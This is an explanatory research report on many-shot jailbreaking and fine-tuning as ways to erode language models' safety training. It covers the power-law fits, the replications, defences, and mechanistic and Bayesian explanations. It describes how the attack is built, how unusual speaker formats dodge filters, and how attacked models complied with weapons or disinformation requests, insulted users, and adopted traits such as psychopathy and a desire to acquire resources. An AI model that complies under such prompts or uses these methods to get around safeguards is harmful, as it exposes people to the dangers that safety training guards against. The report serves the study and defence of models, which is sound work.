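# Power laws in the erosion of safety training by many-shot prompting and fine-tuning

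## What are safety training, its erosion and a power law?

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. It comes after the model has learned most of what it knows. Researchers have found that they can reliably undo it by filling a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, or by training the model further on a small amount of new data. In some of these experiments, safe behaviour declines smoothly as the number of examples grows, and occasionally the decline follows a power law. If these patterns prove reliable, developers could use them to forecast how a model's behaviour will change.

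### Training, and two ways to undo part of it

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output) so that it gives more probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text with more of the same, including harmful text. Developers then train it further. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes doing this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless, so safety training happens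 in the same stage as training for other abilities.

Safety training also seems to leave most of the model's knowledge in place. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after the human-feedback stage on multiple-choice exam questions, and the two versions did equally well on average. Exam questions are very different from dangerous requests, but the result suggests that a model able to write a harmful answer before safety training can probably still write it afterwards. Safety training makes the model less likely to do so, and erosion means that this likelihood rises again.

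Many-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. A model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will usually supply the French. Each example, a question with its answer, is called a shot. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to overcome safety training. The attacker writes dozens or hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the technique, reports that models still refused after a handful of such exchanges but answered after a very large number, up to 256 in the tests. The attack became practical only when models could read long prompts. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues,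 2024), the research paper behind that account, reports that the maximum prompt length grew from around 4,000 tokens to 10 million over 2023. The attack's effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, so the model behaves as it originally did in a new conversation.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the weights, so its effects carry into every later conversation with that copy of the model. Companies fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to their own documents, and this can weaken safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 on recent news articles and gave examples of safety behaviour the model lost. Losing earlier learned behaviour in this way is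 called forgetting, and sometimes very few fine-tuning examples are enough to cause it.

The two routes are also measured differently. The amount of prompting is the number of shots, while the amount of fine-tuning could be the number of examples, the number of weight updates, or the number of weights the training changes. A formula that works for one route may not work for the other.

### Measuring a harmful answer

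The obvious measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of test requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues judged the answers with a classifier, a separate program that sorts refusals from compliance. The rate is easy to understand but hard to measure when it is low. If the model complies once in 3,000 times, a test of 100 requests will usually produce no harmful answers.

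Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this problem. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, so a lower NLL means a likelier answer. An NLL of 0 means the model is certain of the answer, and each extra unit divides the probability by about 2.7. The same quantity, called loss, is the standard measure in pretraining. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 10%, its negative logarithm is 2.3. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens that the model has to predict.

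For many-shot prompts, Anil and colleagues choose a harmful answer in advance, give the model n examples and a final question, and measure the NLL of that answer. They then average over many draws of examples and questions. The model doesn't have to generate the answer, so this measure can detect a change while harmful output is still very rare.

A drawback of the NLL is that it measures the probability of one exact wording, while a model can be harmful in countless wordings. For whole free-text insults, Anil and colleagues plot NLLs above 100, a probability with more than forty zeros after the decimal point, yet with enough shots the model insulted users almost every time. The NLL closely reflects how often the model responds harmfully only when the answer is a single word, such as yes or no.

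### The power law

The formula that Anil and colleagues fitted to their measurements is

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of shots. The exponent, α, sets how fast the NLL falls as examples are added. K is the floor, the NLL that no number of examples gets below. When K is zero, plotting the formula with both axes on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. C sets the height of that line, its intercept, and a higher intercept means that harmful answers start out less likely. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a gauge of how the model behaves with no examples at all. Strictly, the formula has no finite value at zero shots, and C is the height of the line at one.

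In an invented example with C = 8 and α = 0.5, we track one fixed harmful answer, first with no floor and then with a floor of 2.

| Shots | NLL with K = 0 | Probability | NLL with K = 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 6 | 0.25% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 3 | 5.0% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 | 8.2% |

With no floor, every fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL, with no sudden change at any point. But someone who ran 100 trials at each length and counted harmful answers would expect to see none at one shot, about two at four shots, and 61 at 256, and could conclude that the behaviour had switched on somewhere in between. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the same effect for model size. If the NLL of each token in a correct answer falls as a power law towards zero,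 the chance of getting the whole answer right is the exponential of minus a power law, which stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs. A sudden jump in behaviour is therefore compatible with a smooth power law in the NLL, but does not prove that there is one.

If the floor K is 2, the probability never exceeds 13.5%, however long the prompt. Such a limit would be very useful to a developer, and much of the practical interest in these curves is in whether K is really above zero.

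An average NLL converts accurately into a probability only when the requests have similar NLLs. Suppose half of the test requests have an NLL of 0 and the other half an NLL of 4. The average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 13.5%, but the model would give the harmful answer about 51% of the time.

### Answers and dispositions

Developers count a model's answers to learn about its disposition, which is its stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. One changed answer is poor evidence of a changed disposition, because models usually pick their words partly at random. An unchanged model can refuse a request one day and answer it the next.

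Fine-tuning also changes a surprising number of individual answers. Kalajdzievski trained the Llama 2 model on 6,400 harmless instruction-following examples and then gave it a hard multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model chose a different answer on 32.8% of the questions. Kalajdzievski concludes that accuracy scores can hide forgetting, which seems right. We could also learn little from a single question, since so many answers changed while overall accuracy stayed roughly the same.

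The range of topics in the examples also affects whether the attack works. When Anil and colleagues filled prompts with harmful examples about discrimination only, the attack failed on requests about deception, but it worked when the examples covered a wide mix of other topics. A model that has started to comply with harmful requests on one subject may still refuse as often as before on another.

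The word "erosion" is also harder to apply to prompts. A many-shot prompt does not change the model's weights, so one could fairly say that it changes no disposition and only brings out one the model already had, which is to follow a long enough pattern. The curve is still useful, because developers want to know how much prompting this takes, but a result about prompts is by itself weak evidence about lasting change.

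### Four tests of a usable law

The best precedent for a curve that people could use to predict results in advance is the scaling law for pretraining loss. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results from it, the company used this fit to predict the model's final loss on a body of code outside the training set. The prediction was highly accurate. The formula has the same shape as the many-shot one, with computing power in place of shots, but its floor has a different meaning. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines the floor as the lowest loss a model could reach with unlimited size and data. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable even for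 a perfect model.

By the standard of that precedent, a usable law of erosion should fit the measured range better than rival formulas do, predict results beyond that range, and carry over to other models and behaviours. It should also allow a developer to work out what an intervention will do.

Fit is the easiest to achieve and the least informative. In the earlier invented model with a floor of 2, a researcher who can test no more than 16 shots would measure 10, 6 and 4 at 1, 4 and 16 shots. A power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.33 gives 10, 6.3 and 4, close enough for ordinary noise to hide the difference. At 4,096 shots, however, the curve without a floor gives the harmful answer a probability of 53%, while the curve with a floor gives 12%.

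The same problem occurs with measured data. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared several formulas on small models trained on artificial data. A power law with one extra parameter fitted the full curves slightly better than the plain version, with an error of 0.0272 against 0.0274. But when both were fitted to only the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest, the version with the extra parameter did much worse, with an error of 0.114 against 0.062.

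Even the pretraining law has a mixed record of carrying over from loss to particular abilities. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest, and did well except on the easiest group, where the model fell short of the forecast. The company conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further, in a remark quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would turn up at which level of loss. That is too strong for the programming forecasts, but he is right that predicting a particular behaviour from a smooth loss is difficult. Pretraining loss, as Kaplan points out, does not cover the refusal of harmful requests.

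The law also assumes that the training method stays the same. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with the same methodology as GPT-4. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Their figures track loss against calendar date rather than computing power, so they do not refute the formula, but extending the earlier trend would have predicted a much slower fall.

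A power law is most useful for guiding decisions. Researchers used the pretraining law to decide how large a model to build for a given budget. Kalajdzievski recounts that the first advice was to train very large models on comparatively little data. Later work with a different training schedule corrected this advice, favouring smaller models and more data, and produced a model with 70 billion weights that competed with others more than twice its size.

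For erosion, the corresponding question is which of the three numbers, C, α or K, a given kind of safety training will change. In the invented example without a floor, the NLL reaches 1 at 64 shots. Doubling C raises that to 256 shots, halving α raises it to 4,096, and raising K above 1 keeps the NLL from ever reaching 1. A developer who can predict which of these will happen can judge whether the training is worth doing before running it, instead of having to refit the curve after every round.

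## How does harmful output grow with the number of examples in a prompt?

C, α and K are useful for making decisions only if real models follow the formula, and most of the evidence that they do comes from one set of experiments. Anil and colleagues tested five models that newer ones have since replaced: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Harmful output rose with the number of shots in each of their main tests. The evidence that it rises along a power law is good for one-word answers but much weaker for real harmful requests.

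### The 2024 experiments

The experiments covered three kinds of bad behaviour. The first was complying with requests that large developers' usage policies forbid, such as those for help with weapons or disinformation. Anil and colleagues call these malicious use cases. The second was agreeing with malign personality traits, mainly psychopathy. The model answered yes/no questions, and the answer a person with the trait would give counted as harmful. The third was insulting the user. The 568 questions used for this were harmless (one asked about Cantonese opera), but the assistant in the examples answered with abuse.

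Some of these behaviours are more worrying than others. A usable answer to a question about weapons could get someone hurt, while a model that answers "yes" to a statement a psychopath would endorse has produced only a word and may be playing a role. But one-word answers are much easier to measure, so the least worrying behaviour produces the cleanest curves.

Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 to classify answers on the malicious use cases as refusals or potentially harmful responses. It was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 hand-labelled answers. They also used Claude 2.0 to detect insults. Measuring the NLL of a prepared answer requires access to the model's probabilities, which Google DeepMind did not provide at the time, so they left its models out of the comparison between developers.

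### Harmful-response rates

On the malicious use cases, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
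| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

There is almost no harmful output with up to eight shots. Every rate is a multiple of 1/256, so 0.4% probably represents a single answer, which a classifier with a 2% error rate could easily have mislabeled. Most of the rise comes between 16 and 128 shots.

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. The table supports the claim about 5 shots, but "consistently" is generous for violent and hateful requests, since Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to about six in ten of them at 205 shots. The rate for insults passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256, whereas deception took about 128 shots to reach 50%. The number of examples needed to overcome safety training therefore depends on the type of request, even within one model.

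With about 128 examples in the prompt, all five models gave the psychopathic answer to the personality questions nearly every time, although Llama 2's 4,096-token limit restricted how many examples it could take. Claude 2.0 also adopted four other traits almost completely: Machiavellianism, narcissism, a belief that the ends justify the means, and a desire to acquire resources.

The longest prompts for the malicious use cases were nearly 70,000 tokens long, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in the harmful-response rate. That seems right for three of the four categories, but the rate for discrimination rose only from 64.5% to 67.6% between 128 and 205 shots. The results have no error bars because the team preferred to use its computing resources to measure trends across several datasets rather than get precise numbers on one. With 256 questions, the sampling error on a rate near 65% is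 about six points either way, so the discrimination figures could reflect either a continuing rise or the start of a plateau.

### How far the NLL curves support a power law

Many formulas would produce a rate that climbs from zero to 70%, so the case for a power law depends on whether the NLLs form straight lines on log-log axes.

For the personality questions, the lines run from about 2 to 128 shots, and the NLLs span several powers of ten, down to around 0.001. For a one-word answer, that corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. The curves would have flattened out earlier if the floor K were much above 0.001, so a long enough prompt can change the answers to these questions almost completely.

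The lines are not straight from the beginning, however. Anil and colleagues describe the models as entering the straight stretch once they have enough shots. In an appendix they try a modified formula, which they call a bounded power law:

NLL = C × (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant, n_c, marks roughly where the decline begins. The curve is nearly flat when n is far below n_c and behaves like the ordinary power law when n is far above it. Unlike the ordinary power law, the formula also gives a finite value at zero shots. It described the psychopathy results accurately even at small n, in models from an older family than Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit well simply because it has an extra constant to adjust.

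It is harder to tell whether the harmful requests follow a power law. Their NLL curves cover only 1 to 64 shots, on a plot whose NLL axis runs from about 400 to 560. The values are high because each prepared answer is a long passage and the NLLs of all its tokens are added together. Suppose a curve fell from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64, the full height of the plot. A power law with no floor would pass through 473 at eight shots, while a logarithmic formula, which subtracts the same amount each time the shots double, would pass through 480. Without error bars, it would be difficult to tell which formula was correct, but at 4,096 shots the power law gives 286 and the logarithmic formula gives 240.

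The curves also look smoother than they would if each point came from a separate sample. Anil and colleagues scored all 64 answers in a 64-example prompt in a single pass, so the tenth answer, for instance, serves as a measurement at nine shots. Largely the same questions and answers therefore appear at every length. This is a sensible way to reveal a trend with little compute, but neighbouring points on the curve are not independent evidence of its shape.

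The four categories of harmful request have similar exponents despite their very different content, which favours a common law. The lines differ in height, but height depends partly on the length of the prepared answers, so it is a poor guide to which requests the model is most likely to refuse.

The ranges 1 to 64 and 2 to 128 each span a factor of 64. Anil and colleagues say the power law holds up to hundreds of shots, but for harmful requests the NLL curves stop at 64 shots and only the rates continue to 205.

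### The same curve on harmless tasks

In-context learning shows a similar pattern on ordinary tasks. Anil and colleagues tested six public question sets unrelated to safety, covering logic, trivia, common sense, common misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns and fact-checking. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer again fell roughly as a power law between about 2 and 128 shots.

Harmful and harmless tasks produce the same kind of curve, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with bad examples, though it doesn't explain why in-context learning produces such a curve. If so, developers will struggle to block the attack without also making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. But the comparison is loose, because the six harmless tests used the pretrained model from which Anthropic built Claude 2.0, before any safety training. They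 measure how fast a model learns a pattern it hasn't been trained to resist, whereas the harmful tests measure how fast it learns one that it has. Testing harmless tasks on Claude 2.0 itself would have made a closer comparison.

### What shifts the curve

Changing the prompt format shifts the intercept but leaves the exponent roughly unchanged. Anil and colleagues tried three ways of relabelling the speakers in the example conversations, using the insults test. The lines moved down, which means the attack became somewhat stronger, but their slopes stayed much the same. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happened because the altered formats looked less like the conversations used in safety training.

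Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal activity at unfamiliar speaker labels came to resemble its activity at the usual ones. The model apparently infers from the prompt which speaker each label marks, then learns from further examples at its normal speed. This would explain why unfamiliar labels shift only the intercept of the power law. A filter for the standard format would therefore be a weak defence, because examples in another format remain just as useful to an attacker.

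Combining the examples with a second, unrelated jailbreak raised the harmful-response rate at every length tested, so fewer shots were enough.

Anil and colleagues compared five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled only from "tiny" to "huge". On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. Small differences in the exponent can greatly change the number of examples needed. In the earlier invented example with C = 8 and no floor, bringing the NLL down to 1 takes 64 shots when α is 0.5 but only 32 when α is 0.6.

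If this pattern is general, models become easier to jailbreak in this way as they grow, unless developers counter it. It makes sense that a model better at picking up patterns should also be better at picking up harmful ones. But the comparison covers only one model family from one developer, and none of the later studies discussed below repeated it.

### How broad the change is

Examples about discrimination alone failed on requests about deception, while a mix of other topics, without deception, worked about as well as examples of deception itself. Most likely, the model extends a pattern about as far as the variety of the examples supports. Discrimination alone should have been enough if harmful examples simply switched refusal off, and the mix should have failed if the model learned one topic at a time. An assistant that has only made discriminatory arguments might well have limits elsewhere,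 whereas one that has helped with many kinds of harm probably has few.

Anil and colleagues repeated the test for all four categories, each time excluding the topic of the final request from the examples. In most categories the attack was somewhat weaker, but it still improved with more shots. Some of what the model learns from the examples therefore seems specific to their topic.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that exposure to narrow harmful examples in a prompt was not sufficient by itself to cause bad behaviour on unrelated questions. Such behaviour was more common when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue than when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect also varied with the content and the model. A standard many-shot prompt uses the more dangerous framing, because it presents the examples as the assistant's own earlier replies.

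These findings are in some tension. The effects of narrow examples spread widely in some of the 2026 tests but did not carry over from discrimination to deception in Claude 2.0. Both results may well be correct, since the models and behaviours differ.

### Replications

The same paper includes the first replication, in which a separate part of the team used its own code to test Claude 2.0 on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier method in the benchmark's published results for Claude 2.0. Choosing examples from the same category as the final request raised the success rate, especially when there were few examples, which fits the finding that some of the learning is specific to the topic. Anil and colleagues warn against treating the categories with low success rates as safe,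 because they also had the fewest examples in the prompts. The replication measured only success rates, so it confirms that harmful output rises with the number of shots but does not test the power law.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the NLL measurements on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Panickssery was also one of the original team, so this is a new model and a new set-up more than an independent check. They used up to 48 shots, and the NLL of harmful answers again fell as examples accumulated. Two other language models judged whether the answers were appropriate. Before any added protection, the share of inappropriate answers was as follows, with a range where the judges disagreed:

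| Test set | 0 shots | 4 shots | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, second set | 1% | 6–7% | 29% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, third set | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% (28 shots) |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% (48 shots) |

As with Claude 2.0, the model began insulting users after a handful of examples but took many more to comply with harmful requests. The two models come from different developers, so the shared order suggests the pattern may be general.

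The slope that Ackerman and Panickssery fitted implies that the average NLL per token fell by less than a fifth between one shot and 48, yet insulting answers became almost universal. A small change per token adds up over a long answer, and a model that begins a reply with abuse is likely to continue that way.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), a team with no members in common with the original one, provide a more independent check in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used the same collection of personality questions on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, along with two personas that are odd but not necessarily harmful, one that subscribes to moral nihilism and one that believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions.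 The matching answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half, so a model could not score well just by agreeing with everything.

Bigelow and colleagues plotted the probability of the matching answer instead of its NLL, and found an S-shaped curve. The probability rose slowly at first, climbed quickly around 50%, and levelled off near its maximum within 128 shots. The high maximum was expected, because they had chosen questions on which they thought the models would get close to 100% by then. The curve's shape is more informative because it resembles what a falling power law in the NLL produces for one-word answers. However, they fitted a different formula, derived from a theory of how the model uses evidence. They found similar results when the examples taught the model to attach the wrong labels to financial news, a task that involves no persona.

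Other results fit the formula less well. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) found that the success rate of plain many-shot prompting levelled off or fell slightly between 64 and 128 shots on some open models with around 8 billion weights. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with up to 256 shots and found that the success rate peaked at 64. The second paper's figures need some caution, because it reports the same peak rate, 63.5%, as a 32-shot result elsewhere.

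A power law with a floor is compatible with a harmful-response rate that levels off, but not with one that really falls. This assumes that the rate tracks the NLL, which never rises in the formula as examples are added. The falls so far are small, and noise could account for some of them. Small models also tend to handle very long prompts badly, so they may fail to give a harmful answer without having become any safer. If that explains the falls, the formula would need an upper limit on n that depends on the model.

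*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that long prompts can weaken safety behaviour even when the examples in them are harmless. Instruction training appeared to make Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to 512 harmful examples but more vulnerable after 512 safe ones. Some of the rise in harmful output that researchers attribute to harmful examples could therefore come from prompt length alone. To control for length, researchers can also test prompts of the same length filled with harmless examples and compare the two curves.

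### Measurements on newer models

The rates for Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries are poor predictors of newer models' behavior, partly because developers responded to the finding. Anil and colleagues briefed other AI companies before announcing the attack in April 2024, and Anthropic added mitigations to its own systems. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot prompts, although *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that weaknesses persisted across models.

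Chen and colleagues tested several later commercial and open models without added defences. With 32 shots, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.2% of HarmBench requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.5%. In 2024, Claude 2.0's rates ranged from 4% to 18% with 32 shots and from 39% to 73% with 205. Comparing the later models with Claude 2.0 therefore doesn't, on its own, show progress.

The results are more favourable for longer prompts. At 256 shots, Chen and colleagues measured harmful output rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, far below Claude 2.0 at a similar length. The studies used different questions and judges, but these differences probably don't explain the gap. Both models' rates still rose with the number of shots, but much more slowly. The curves start at 32 shots, so they don't show how many of these requests the models would have answered with no examples.

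The commercial models of 2026 appear to be even harder to jailbreak. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), whose tests include Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that older jailbreaks, including many-shot prompting, are often much less effective on frontier commercial models.

All of these newer results are rates, which alone cannot show whether the exponent has fallen or only the intercept has risen. A model with a higher intercept and an unchanged exponent would also look safe at 256 shots, but a long enough prompt would still overcome its safety training. The NLL could distinguish these cases, but Chen and colleagues note that token probabilities were not available for the commercial models in their main tests. The developers of such models are in the best position to measure the curve.

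## Why would examples in a prompt produce such a curve?

Harmless tasks show the same pattern as harmful ones, so the explanation probably has to come from in-context learning in general. Knowing the mechanism would give a reason to trust the curve at shot counts that nobody has tested. One proposed explanation starts from the parts of a model that carry information from the examples to the final question. Two others describe the model without referring to those parts, as if it were weighing evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for.

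### Averaging inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each with components called attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence.

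In an appendix, Anil and colleagues build a much simplified version of in-context learning from such parts. Early layers collect the content of each example onto the example's last token. A single head in a middle layer then gives those last tokens equal weight and writes their average onto the final question. The remaining layers use this average to produce an answer. If the examples are English words with French translations, the average would amount to something like "translate into French", and the later layers would apply it to the new word. Continuing a repeated sequence with an induction head is a special case of this process.

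The power law comes from the averaging. Each example contributes a slightly different signal, and the average of n random signals misses the long-run average by an error whose typical square shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The rest of the model turns the average into a probability. A small error in one direction raises this probability, and an equal error in the other direction lowers it by nearly as much, so over many prompts these effects cancel. What remains depends on the square of the error:

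average probability ≈ limit + c/n

If the limit is near the highest probability the circuit can produce, errors can only lower the probability, so c is negative and it rises as examples accumulate. The NLL then follows a power law with an exponent of 1, and its floor K is minus the logarithm of the limit.

Anil and colleagues also found a second mechanism that produces the same exponent. A prompt begins with a marker for the start of the text, and an attention head always puts some of its weight on this marker. If the marker weighs as much as four examples, its share in a prompt with n examples is 4/(n + 4), which is 80% with one example, 50% with four, 20% with 16 and about 6% with 64. As n grows, more of the weight goes to the examples and the marker's share falls, eventually in proportion to 1/n.

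Arora and colleagues argue that this simplified model must be missing the real mechanism, because it predicts a pure power law while formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. That conclusion seems too strong, because the first derivation holds only when n is large and so makes no prediction about the first few shots. The start marker's share levels off at small n and exactly follows the bounded power law, with n_c = 4 and α = 1.

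The exponent is a bigger problem, because both routes give an exponent of 1 for every task and model, while the exponents Anil and colleagues measured grew with model size on many tasks. An exponent of 1 also fits the results for harmful requests badly. If an NLL falls from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64 with an exponent of 1 and a floor, 89% of the decline comes by the eighth shot. The real curves looked roughly straight on log-log axes, and on a straight line only 54% of the decline would come by then.

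Anil and colleagues left it to future work to test these mechanisms in real models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provides some evidence on the general design, from experiments that disabled different heads in 12 language models. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task as a whole, and much less on induction heads, especially in larger models. This supports the idea of a head that passes on a summary of the task, which Anil and colleagues had borrowed from earlier work on function vectors. It counts against the simpler idea that induction heads copy answers, although Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. Their experiments used a few examples rather than hundreds, and knowing which heads matter does not explain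 how fast their output improves.

### Weighing two possible tasks

Arora and colleagues ask how an ideal learner would respond to the examples, leaving aside the model's internal parts. Suppose a model has to infer which of several tasks it is performing. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each task before any examples, and uses Bayes' theorem to turn this into a posterior, the probability of each task given the examples.

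The simplest case has two tasks, complying with harmful requests and refusing them. Call their priors ρ₊ and ρ₋. A compliant answer has probability P₊ if the task is to comply and a lower probability P₋ if the task is to refuse. By Bayes' theorem, one compliant example multiplies the odds of complying against refusing by P₊/P₋. If each further example does the same, the odds after n examples are

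(ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^n

The model still has to predict the next answer. It takes the probability of a compliant answer under each task and weights it by how likely that task now is. This gives the two-task form of the Bayesian law:

probability of a compliant answer = (P₊^(n+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(n+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^n ρ₊ + P₋^n ρ₋)

The denominator is the total probability of n compliant answers in a row, and the numerator is the total probability of n + 1. The fraction is therefore the chance that the next answer is compliant too.

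Arora and colleagues also add an efficiency coefficient, which multiplies n wherever n stands for the number of examples. (They call it K, but it is called E here to avoid confusion with the floor.) A real example consists of many tokens, and some examples are more informative than others, so one example need not count as exactly one update. If E is 0.25, four examples count as one update.

In an invented case, P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.05, E is 0.25, and the odds of complying start at 1 to 1,024. A full update multiplies the odds by 16, so each example multiplies them by the fourth root of 16, which is 2.

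| Examples | Odds of complying to refusing | Probability of a compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 42.5% |
| 15 | 32 to 1 | 77.7% |
| 20 | 1,024 to 1 | 79.9% |

The odds double at every step, but almost all of the visible change comes between five and 15 examples. P₋ sets roughly where the curve starts, and P₊ sets where it ends. The prior determines how many examples it takes for the change to arrive, and E determines how quickly the evidence builds up. C, α and K only describe the shape of a curve. The main attraction of the Bayesian law is that its parameters could in principle show whether safety training has changed what a model knows how to do or only how likely it is to do it.

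They also imply that safety training adds little protection against long prompts if it mainly lowers the prior, as Arora and colleagues argue. In this case, halving the prior odds of complying forces an attacker to add just one more example, and cutting them by a factor of a million requires only 20 more. As long as the prior is above zero and each example favours complying, a long enough prompt will make the model likely to comply.

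The derivation assumes, unrealistically, that all the examples are identical. Without this assumption, each example would multiply the odds by a different amount, and the average probability over many prompts would no longer reduce to a short formula. Arora and colleagues point out that other formulas for average behaviour, including the power law, make the same assumption. It matters more for the Bayesian law, though, because that law's parameters are meant to be interpretable. Many-shot prompts mix flagrantly harmful exchanges with ones that a cautious model might have produced anyway, and the second kind should hardly change the odds. The efficiency coefficient can account for how informative the examples are on average, but not for the variation between them.

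In one check of the parameters, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, each used equally often, so they knew the correct prior in advance. The priors they recovered from the models' learning curves were noisy but roughly equal, as expected. The efficiency coefficient also tended to rise with the length of each example, as it should if longer examples carry more information. They had to simplify the law to get estimates this usable. With five tasks, the full version has 31 numbers to fit, including the efficiency coefficient, and most of them can't be observed directly. They cut the total to 16 by requiring some of the numbers to be equal.

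However, the Bayesian law eventually produces an exponential decline rather than a power law. Once complying is by far the more likely task, the gap between the NLL and its floor shrinks by a constant factor with each example. In the invented case, the NLL is 0.029 above its floor after 15 examples and 0.0009 above it after 20. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, that gap would shrink by only a quarter over the same five examples. Averaging might hide the difference, since the mean of many exponential declines with different speeds can look much like a power law. But then the straight lines on log-log axes would come from the mix of questions, and a different set of questions could make them curve.

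### Discounting the evidence

Bigelow and colleagues keep the Bayesian framework but make later examples count for less. They work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition. In the two-task law, the log odds start at a level that the prior sets and then rise by the same amount with each example. In their version, the log odds are

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of shots, and b is the log prior odds, which is negative if the trained behaviour starts out more likely. γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how heavily to discount it. The term a m represents activation steering, a second way of changing behaviour. Researchers take the average difference between a model's internal activations on two contrasting sets of text, then add m times that difference to the activations while the model is running. The coefficient a is the effect on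 the log odds per unit of m. Without steering, m is zero and the term disappears.

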